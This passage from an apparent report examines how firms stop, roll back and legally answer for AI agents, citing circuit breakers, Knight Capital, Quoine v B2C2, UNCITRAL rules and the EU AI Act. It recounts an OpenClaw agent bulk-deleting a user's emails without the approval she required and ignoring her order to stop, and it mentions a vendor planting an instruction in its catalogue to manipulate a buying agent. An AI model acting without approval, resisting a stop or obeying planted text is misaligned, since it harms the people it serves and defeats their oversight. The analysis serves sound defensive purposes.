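A circuit breaker with a low threshold halts activity that would have been fine, and one with a high threshold lets more damage happen first. US exchanges have made both mistakes. Their first breaker, introduced in 1988, was set to halt trading if the Dow Jones index fell 250 points, then about 12 per cent. As share prices rose, the same number of points became a smaller percentage. On 27 October 1997 a fall of 350 points, the threshold by then, halted trading at only 4.54 per cent. The index had fallen by at least that percentage on 11 earlier days since 1945, and SEC staff found little evidence that the market was short of buyers.

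The exchanges then raised the first threshold to 10 per cent. The Dow fell about 9 per cent in the flash crash, so share trading continued, although futures trading paused for five seconds. The exchanges chose the current levels in response.

A firm can calculate the same trade-off for its ordering agent. Suppose that 2 per cent of orders normally fail a price check, and that a fault costing £200 a minute raises this to 10 per cent. The agent places 100 orders every five minutes over an eight-hour day, and a breaker counts the failures in each batch of 100.

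| Failures that trigger a halt | False alarms | Average time to halt a real fault | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 in 100 | About 5 a day | 5 minutes | £1,000 |
| 8 in 100 | One in 11 days | 6 minutes | £1,300 |
| 10 in 100 | One in 300 days | 9 minutes | £1,800 |
| 15 in 100 | Almost none | 69 minutes | £13,800 |

If each false alarm costs £2,000 in delayed orders and staff time, the lowest threshold costs about £10,000 a day to save £800 in each real incident. A threshold of ten is much better. The calculation assumes that failures are independent, so one supplier's price rise could cause more false alarms than the table shows.

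A circuit breaker can also respond in stages. Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026) reports that on 28 July 2026 South Korea's exchange first restricted program trading, then halted its main market when the index had been down more than 8 per cent for over a minute. The one-minute wait prevents brief dips from triggering a halt. A firm could restrict its agents first and let staff continue to place orders by hand.

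Thresholds may also need to change with the time of day. US exchanges were due to begin overnight trading late on 6 December 2026 (ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026)), and the New York Stock Exchange planned 20 per cent price limits for these hours (EconoTimes' *NYSE plans overnight stock trading with 20% price limits* (2026)). Wide limits make sense when few people are trading, because one order can move the price a long way, but they also allow a larger mistake before anything stops it.

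### Stopping an AI agent

A breaker responds only to what it measures, so people also need a way to stop an agent themselves. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, described on X how an OpenClaw agent had deleted emails while she was trying to stop it. By her account, events went as follows:

1. For weeks, Yue tried the agent on a small test inbox, and it worked well.
2. She then asked it to suggest what to delete or archive in her real inbox, and told it to do nothing until she approved.
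3. The real inbox was so large that the software condensed the agent's earlier messages to make room. The instruction to wait disappeared.
4. The agent began deleting emails in bulk. Yue told it to stop from her phone, but it continued.
5. She ran to the computer where the agent was running and stopped it there.

In one case, an agent binned or archived hundreds of emails. A message asking an agent to stop is more input for the language model, which may process it late or fail to follow it. A reliable stop has to work outside the model, in the harness that carries out its actions or in the systems that receive them.

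One way to stop an agent is to revoke its credentials, the passwords and digital keys that let it use other systems. The purchasing system will then reject its next order even if the agent is still running. This works best if each agent has its own credentials, because revoking a shared password also stops everything else that uses it. However, some systems accept a digital pass until it expires, without checking whether the issuer has cancelled it. If the faulty agent's pass had an hour left, the agent could place another 1,200 orders, costing £12,000.

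The stop must also reach every agent that the first one started. If an agent starts ten others and each of those starts ten more, stopping the first leaves 110 running. The firm therefore needs a record of which agent started which. It should block new agents from starting before it stops the existing ones, or an agent that is still running may start another. It also has to cancel scheduled tasks and unsent messages, which can take effect after every agent has stopped.

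Automatic expiry stops any agent the firm misses. Suppose each agent has permission to work for only two minutes at a time, and a control system keeps renewing that permission. Once renewals stop, a missed agent can place at most 40 more orders. But healthy agents also stop if the control system fails.

All of this still needs a person who can act without calling a meeting. Knight Capital's technicians, for example, had no guidance on when to disconnect their router. If a named manager on duty could decide in five minutes instead of 60, the ordering agent would run for 40 minutes instead of 95 and the firm would lose £8,000.

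The manager should often stop the agent before being sure that anything is wrong. If a mistaken stop costs £2,000, and letting a faulty agent run for an hour during an investigation costs £12,000, stopping first is cheaper whenever the chance of a real fault is above one in seven. If the chance is one in four, the manager should stop the agent even though three in four such stops would be mistakes. A manager who expects blame for every mistaken stop will wait too long, so the firm has to say beforehand that such mistakes are acceptable. The firm can require a second person's approval to restart the agent, since restarting is less urgent.

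Gardhouse and colleagues argue that intermittent oversight does not equip regulators to intervene in agents' actions. A firm's own staff therefore need to be able to stop its agents, and they need practice. The MWCB Working Group reports that the industry tests the market-wide circuit breaker four times a year, and recommends that important trading firms prove each year that they can receive a halt, resume and send orders afterwards.

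### Work left half finished

Stopping an agent can itself do damage. Suppose an agent is moving 10,000 customer accounts to a new system, deleting each old record after copying it. If a manager stops it after 6,000, neither system has a complete list, and staff may tell thousands of customers that they have no account. If a manager stops an agent that handles orders after it has charged a customer but before it has ordered the goods, the customer has paid for something nobody will send.

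The firm can reduce this harm by letting the agent finish its current step before it stops. At £200 a minute, a two-minute delay costs the firm £400, which may be less than the cost of sorting out a half-finished task. But waiting is a bad choice if the current step is itself harmful, such as deleting an inbox, so the firm needs both an orderly stop and an immediate one. It also needs a log of completed steps, kept outside the agent's control, so that a person or another agent can continue from the right place.

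Restarting agents also takes care. Markets Media's *Stock Swoon Tests Market Structure* reported that hundreds of shares in New York were slow to open after a market-wide halt. Exchanges reopen with auctions partly because orders build up during the halt. CME now reopens its main share index futures five minutes before the shares, so traders have some idea of prices before the larger market resumes. A firm with 50 stopped agents could likewise restart five and check their work before restarting the rest.

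### Undoing an agent's actions

Rollback is easiest when everything the agent changed is in the firm's own systems. The firm can restore a copy saved before the mistake, but this also removes every correct change made after the copy was saved. If a firm saves a copy at midnight, an agent corrupts the price list at 10 a.m., and staff notice at 4 p.m., restoring the copy would erase 16 hours of correct changes. If the firm has logged each change separately, it can reverse only the agent's changes and anything that depended on them.

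The agent must not be able to delete the saved copies. Delaying permanent deletion also helps. Gmail, for example, keeps deleted messages in its bin for 30 days, so a user can still restore them after an agent has finished with the inbox.

With staged release, the firm applies a change to a small part of its business first. If an agent has to change 10,000 prices, it might start with 100, wait an hour, change another 900, and wait again before changing the rest. If every new price is wrong and staff notice within an hour, they have 100 prices to correct instead of 10,000. The wait must be longer than the time staff need to notice a problem, and the stages must cover every kind of change. Google's faulty policy change of June 2025 spread so fast because Google had staged the release of the software but not of the policy change.

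Delayed settlement means two sides agree a deal now but exchange the money and goods later. A firm that discovers a wrong order before it pays does not have to ask for a refund. However, the delay does not by itself give the firm a right to cancel. US share trades normally settle on the next business day, but a trader who regrets a purchase the same evening still has to pay for it.

Exchanges can cancel some trades under rules they have set in advance. Nasdaq told the SEC that it would apply its rules on "clearly erroneous" trades during its new night session (SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; The Nasdaq Stock Market LLC; Notice of Filing* (2026)). Traders can read such rules beforehand, unlike the cancellation threshold that exchanges chose after the flash crash.

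If an agent cannot undo an action, it can offset it with a compensating transaction. Suppose an agent charges a customer £500, sends a confirmation and then finds that no lorry can deliver the goods. It can refund the £500 and apologise, but the customer has already read the confirmation and may have taken a day off to wait for the delivery. The agent could avoid this by reserving the lorry first, since that is easy to cancel, then charging the customer, and sending the confirmation last.

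### When another organisation has relied on the deal

These methods work less well once another organisation has acted on what the agent did. Suppose a manufacturer's agent orders £40,000 of custom brackets that nobody needs. The manufacturer can delete the order from its own system in a second, but the order stays in the supplier's. The supplier may already have bought steel, reserved a machine and turned away another customer.

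Suppose the supplier expected to make a profit of £8,000. It has spent £10,000 on steel, which it can resell for £4,000, so it would need £14,000 to be as well off as if the order had gone ahead. The manufacturer has no use for the brackets and would pay up to £40,000 to cancel. Both companies would therefore gain from cancelling for a payment between these amounts, but they have to agree on how to divide the £26,000 difference. They may also disagree about whether the supplier should have noticed that the order was odd. People have to settle these disputes, and if they fail, a court may take months or years to do so.

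The supplier may keep working during the talks. If it spends another £2,000 a day that it cannot recover, five working days of talks add £10,000 to the amount it needs. The manufacturer should therefore ask for a pause before discussing the money. The supplier has more reason to agree if the contract already specifies who pays for a pause.

Cancelling trades on one exchange but not another can make matters worse. After the March 2020 trading halts began, traders completed about 4,400 futures and related options contracts on CME before it stopped trading, and CME let these stand. Options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 trades that arrived after the halts. A trader who had bought an option to limit the risk of a CME future could have lost the option while still holding the future.

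Each additional company involved makes reversal harder. The supplier may have ordered a special coating from a subcontractor that the manufacturer has no contract with and may not know exists. The supplier then has to cancel the coating separately, on whatever terms the subcontractor will accept, before it can tell the manufacturer what the mistake will cost.

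## Legal duties and responsibility for agents' actions

Suppose the manufacturer's agent orders the £40,000 of unwanted brackets at two in the morning, and a manager finds out at nine. The company probably has to pay. An agent cannot own or owe money, so courts generally treat its order as the act of the company that uses it, even if no one there knew about the order when the agent placed it.

### Who is bound by an automated contract

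UNCITRAL (2025), the UN's commission on trade law, sets out this approach in its Model Law on Automated Contracting. Three of its articles bear on the manager's question:

- **Article 5.** A contract is not invalid merely because no person reviewed it.
- **Article 7.** An automated action belongs to the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another method. This holds even if the result was unexpected.
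- **Article 8 (optional).** The supplier cannot rely on the order if the manufacturer could not reasonably have expected it, and the supplier knew or should have known that the manufacturer did not expect it.

The Model Law is a template that becomes law only where a country enacts it. The commission adopted it in July 2024, and the UN General Assembly recommended it to governments that December.

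Even Article 8 would not help the buyer with the brackets if the order looked normal to the supplier. If the agent had offered £40,000 for brackets that the supplier lists at £400, the supplier should have noticed. The vendor that planted an instruction in its catalogue would have an even weaker case for holding the buyer to the order, because it caused the mistake. But the buyer would also have to show that it could not reasonably have expected its agent to follow planted text, and that gets harder as such attacks become better known.

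A private spending limit does not release the company either. If the company had capped the agent at £5,000 an order, a supplier that never saw the cap would have no reason to doubt an order for £40,000. A signed mandate like those AP2 uses would show the supplier the cap. Companies therefore have a legal as well as a technical reason to show counterparties their agents' limits.

In the United States, nearly every state has enacted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which is binding law there. Under it, two companies' electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what they were doing. The act also has a rule on errors, but it mostly protects people who deal with a company's agent. In the version in the West Virginia Legislature's *Effect of change or error*, a person can escape a mistake made while dealing with someone else's electronic agent if:

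- the agent gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the mistake
- the person reports it promptly on learning of it
- the person takes reasonable steps to return anything received, and has not benefited from it.

If a customer types 1,000 instead of 100 and a company's agent accepts the order within a second, the customer may be able to cancel, unless the agent first asked for confirmation. A company that drops the confirmation screen to save a few seconds makes its sales easier to cancel, and it cannot use a contract to remove the customer's right to cancel.

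The company has no matching right when its own agent makes the mistake. It must rely on the general law of mistake, or on a checking procedure both sides agreed to use. For example, two companies might agree that each will check quantities against the usual order size. If a buyer's order for 100 reaches the supplier as 1,000, and only the supplier skipped a check that would have caught the error, the buyer can avoid the order.

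### A trade at 250 times the market price

The general law of mistake may give little help, as a cryptocurrency exchange found in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), decided by the Singapore Court of Appeal. Quoine ran the exchange, and its own program placed most of the standing offers to buy and sell there. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to make the matching changes to this program, which then lost access to prices on other exchanges.

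Six days later, the exchange's software calculated that two customers might be unable to repay their loans. It automatically bought the cryptocurrency they owed, ether, at the best price on offer. A trading company called B2C2 had made that offer, at about 10 bitcoin per ether, when the market price was around 0.04. B2C2's programmer had chosen 10 as a fallback so that the company's software could keep running when the exchange had too few orders to calculate a price.

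B2C2 sold about 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoin in 13 trades. At the market price, it would have received about 12 bitcoin. Quoine noticed the next day, cancelled the trades and took the bitcoin back. B2C2 sued for breach of contract and won.

Quoine's agreement with its users described a completed order as irreversible. Quoine pointed to a risk statement on its website that allowed it to cancel trades made at an "aberrant value", but the court found that the statement was not part of the agreement. Quoine also argued that the buyers had traded by mistake. WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal Clarifies Application of Unilateral Mistake in Algorithmic Trading*, a law firm's summary, explains that the court considered what the programmer knew from the time of writing the program until the contract was formed. The trades would have been open to challenge if the programmer had known, or should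 have known, that only a mistaken buyer would accept such an offer, and had set out to exploit this. The majority found that this had not happened. One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented and would have asked whether the error would have been obvious to a reasonable person who knew the circumstances.

Quoine cancelled the trades after about a day, but it would have been in breach even if it had cancelled them within a minute. A faster response helps only if the contract already gives the firm a right to reverse the deal. Stock exchanges that cancel erroneous trades under published rules have established that right in advance.

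The *Quoine* judgment is binding in Singapore and may persuade courts elsewhere, but it is hard to apply to language-model agents. B2C2's program was deterministic, and a person had chosen the number 10, so the court could ask what that person had in mind. When a language model sets a price, there may be no person who chose it. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* raises the question of whose state of mind should then count, which the court in *Quoine* did not have to answer.

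Companies that trade with each other regularly can settle much of this in advance, because they can agree to override UNCITRAL's rules on attribution and unexpected actions. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a draft set of standard terms for this purpose. The European Law Institute had not approved the May 2026 draft, and the terms would in any case bind only companies that put them in a contract.

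### Oversight under the EU AI Act

Contract law mostly determines who bears a loss after an agent has acted. The EU AI Act, a binding regulation, is meant to prevent some of those losses. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when something is wrong, override or reverse its output, and stop it "in a safe state".

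The duty covers two groups of high-risk systems: AI in products that certain EU safety laws already regulate, and AI intended for eight listed areas, including employment, education and justice. An agent that buys brackets would normally be in neither group, while one that screens job applicants would probably be covered.

Many cases are harder to classify. In a 2023 study of 106 uses of AI, cited by Gardhouse and colleagues, experts could not firmly classify nearly 40 per cent, though the study predates the final Act. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, a general-purpose AI system would count as high-risk unless its provider clearly excludes high-risk uses throughout its instructions, contracts and terms. This would make it harder for providers to avoid the duty with a disclaimer, but the guidelines are not law.

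Article 14 does not apply yet. An amendment that EU governments approved in June 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the eight listed areas and to 2 August 2028 for products.

If an employer's agent screens 20 job applications a minute, no reviewer can check every decision. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that Article 14 wrongly assumes both that people can follow an agent's behaviour as it happens and that stopping or reversing it is technically possible. They point out that an automatic kill switch works only if somebody has foreseen what should trigger it, and that a rollback needs a safe state to return to.

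The objection to kill switches is weaker when a person presses the button, because nobody has to define the trigger in advance. But the person still has to notice the problem, and by then the agent may have rejected a thousand applicants, some of whom have taken other jobs. Article 14 requires only measures that are "appropriate and proportionate", so a provider could reasonably argue that preset limits, random checks and a circuit breaker amount to effective oversight of a fast agent. Technical standards are supposed to make the duties more precise, and Gardhouse and colleagues expected them by the end of 2026.

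They also identify a gap between the duties of providers and those of deployers, the organisations that use the systems. A provider must build in oversight measures or specify them for the deployer. The deployer must follow the instructions for use, monitor the system, suspend it if certain risks arise, and assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. However, Gardhouse and colleagues find no clear duty on the deployer to put the provider's more complex measures into practice, so the employer in the example could have a well-designed stop button but nobody watching the screen.

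### Trading rules as a precedent

EU financial law addresses fast software more specifically. MiFID II, the main EU law on investment services, and a detailed 2017 regulation set binding rules for investment firms that trade by algorithm.

| | AI Act, high-risk systems | EU algorithmic trading rules |
|---|---|---|
| Duties apply from | December 2027 or August 2028 | January 2018 |
| Checks before use | Provider usually assesses its own system | Firm tests the algorithm, then releases it within preset limits |
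| Limits on actions | No general figures or categories | Firm must limit the price, value and volume of orders, and the number of messages |
| Monitoring | People must be able to detect anomalies | Real-time monitoring, with alerts within five seconds |
| Stopping | "Stop" button or similar procedure | Firm must be able to cancel any or all unexecuted orders immediately |

The trading rules also require a firm's compliance staff either to have access to the kill function or to be able at all times to contact someone who does. The firm must also be able to identify which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order, so staff should not need to spend most of an emergency looking for the source, as Knight Capital's staff did.

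Knight lost about $170,000 a second on average, so an alert after five seconds would have come before the loss reached $1 million. But Knight's staff had already ignored 97 warning emails that morning, and an alert helps only if someone reads it and is authorised to act on it. The kill function cancels only orders that have not yet traded. Once another firm has accepted an order, reversing it is as difficult as undoing any other deal between organisations.

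These rules would transfer well to a purchasing agent, whose orders also have a price and a quantity. They would transfer less well to an agent that screens applicants or writes to the police, because the only obvious number to cap is how many times it acts. The same is true of the US market access rule.

### Guidance and voluntary commitments

Governments have written more advice than law about agents. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. It advises organisations to limit an agent's tools and permissions in advance, make particular people accountable, decide when a person must approve an action, and test and monitor the agent. These measures are much the same as those in the trading rules, but ignoring them is not in itself illegal. The framework that Reid and colleagues prepared for the Australian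 government is also advice.

Guidance can still have some legal effect. If an agent causes harm and the victim sues for negligence, a court may consider whether the company took precautions that a government had recommended. Guidance is also easier to revise than a regulation, which matters when agents change within months.

In early December 2026, the United States had no general federal law on overseeing AI agents. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals in Congress for regulating the most advanced AI, none of which had become law. Existing law on contracts, negligence and particular industries still applied.

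The federal government has instead obtained promises from developers. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed on 29 September 2026.

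The standards could affect many firms besides the six companies, because many other firms' agents run on models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. But they cover the developers' own controls. A manufacturer that lets an agent place orders hasn't signed up to them, and still has to decide who may stop the agent.

### Whether more rules slow intervention

More rules could make it harder to stop an agent. Frimpong (2026), in *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis*, argues that as regulation grows and AI becomes more complex, an organisation can look better governed while losing control of its systems. Frimpong describes four ways in which this could happen:

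1. Compliance, legal, risk and technology departments each get part of the responsibility, so nobody has enough authority to act.
2. The organisation sets up committees and policies that satisfy outsiders but cannot veto anything.
3. It relies more on outside vendors, whose systems it answers for but cannot inspect or change.
4. People with oversight roles delay because they fear liability or do not know whether the decision is theirs.

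The first and fourth would directly lengthen the time to decide. Suppose five departments oversee the faulty ordering agent, and each takes anywhere from 0 to 60 minutes to reach a decision, with every time equally likely. One department alone would take 30 minutes on average. If all five decide separately and must agree, the firm must wait for the slowest, which takes 50 minutes on average. At £200 a minute, the four extra departments add £4,000 to the loss on average.

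If any one of the five can stop the agent, the firm waits only for the quickest, an average of 10 minutes. The same four departments then save £4,000. So whether adding overseers slows the firm down depends on whether they must all agree to stop the agent.

Frimpong presents the hypothesis as a theory for others to test and does not measure the effect. The paper cites earlier research, some of it Frimpong's own, that found many AI governance roles were advisory and short of resources. Schellman's survey, described earlier, found that the person in charge of AI governance often could not halt a deployment. These findings fit the hypothesis, but they do not show that regulation caused the problem, because roles may be just as weak in firms that face few rules. A better test would compare how long similar firms take to halt a faulty agent before and after a new rule, but hardly anyone has published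 such times.

The main reply is that a clear duty can give somebody the power to act. A compliance officer who can use a legally required kill function is in a stronger position than one who has to persuade the head of sales. The AI Act's requirement that overseers have authority could have a similar effect. Frimpong largely accepts this point and does not oppose regulation. The paper recommends clear ownership, concentrated veto power and the right to pause a system. It also argues that regulators should check whether an organisation can actually intervene, not only whether it has the right committees and documents.

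The reply also lacks direct evidence, and Knight Capital is a partial counterexample. In August 2012 Knight already had a general duty to have controls under the market access rule, but that duty had not given anyone clear authority to disconnect the router.

Letting any department stop the agent will cause more mistaken stops. If each costs £2,000, as in the earlier example, the firm in the calculation still does better than with a single overseer as long as there are fewer than two extra mistaken stops for every real fault.
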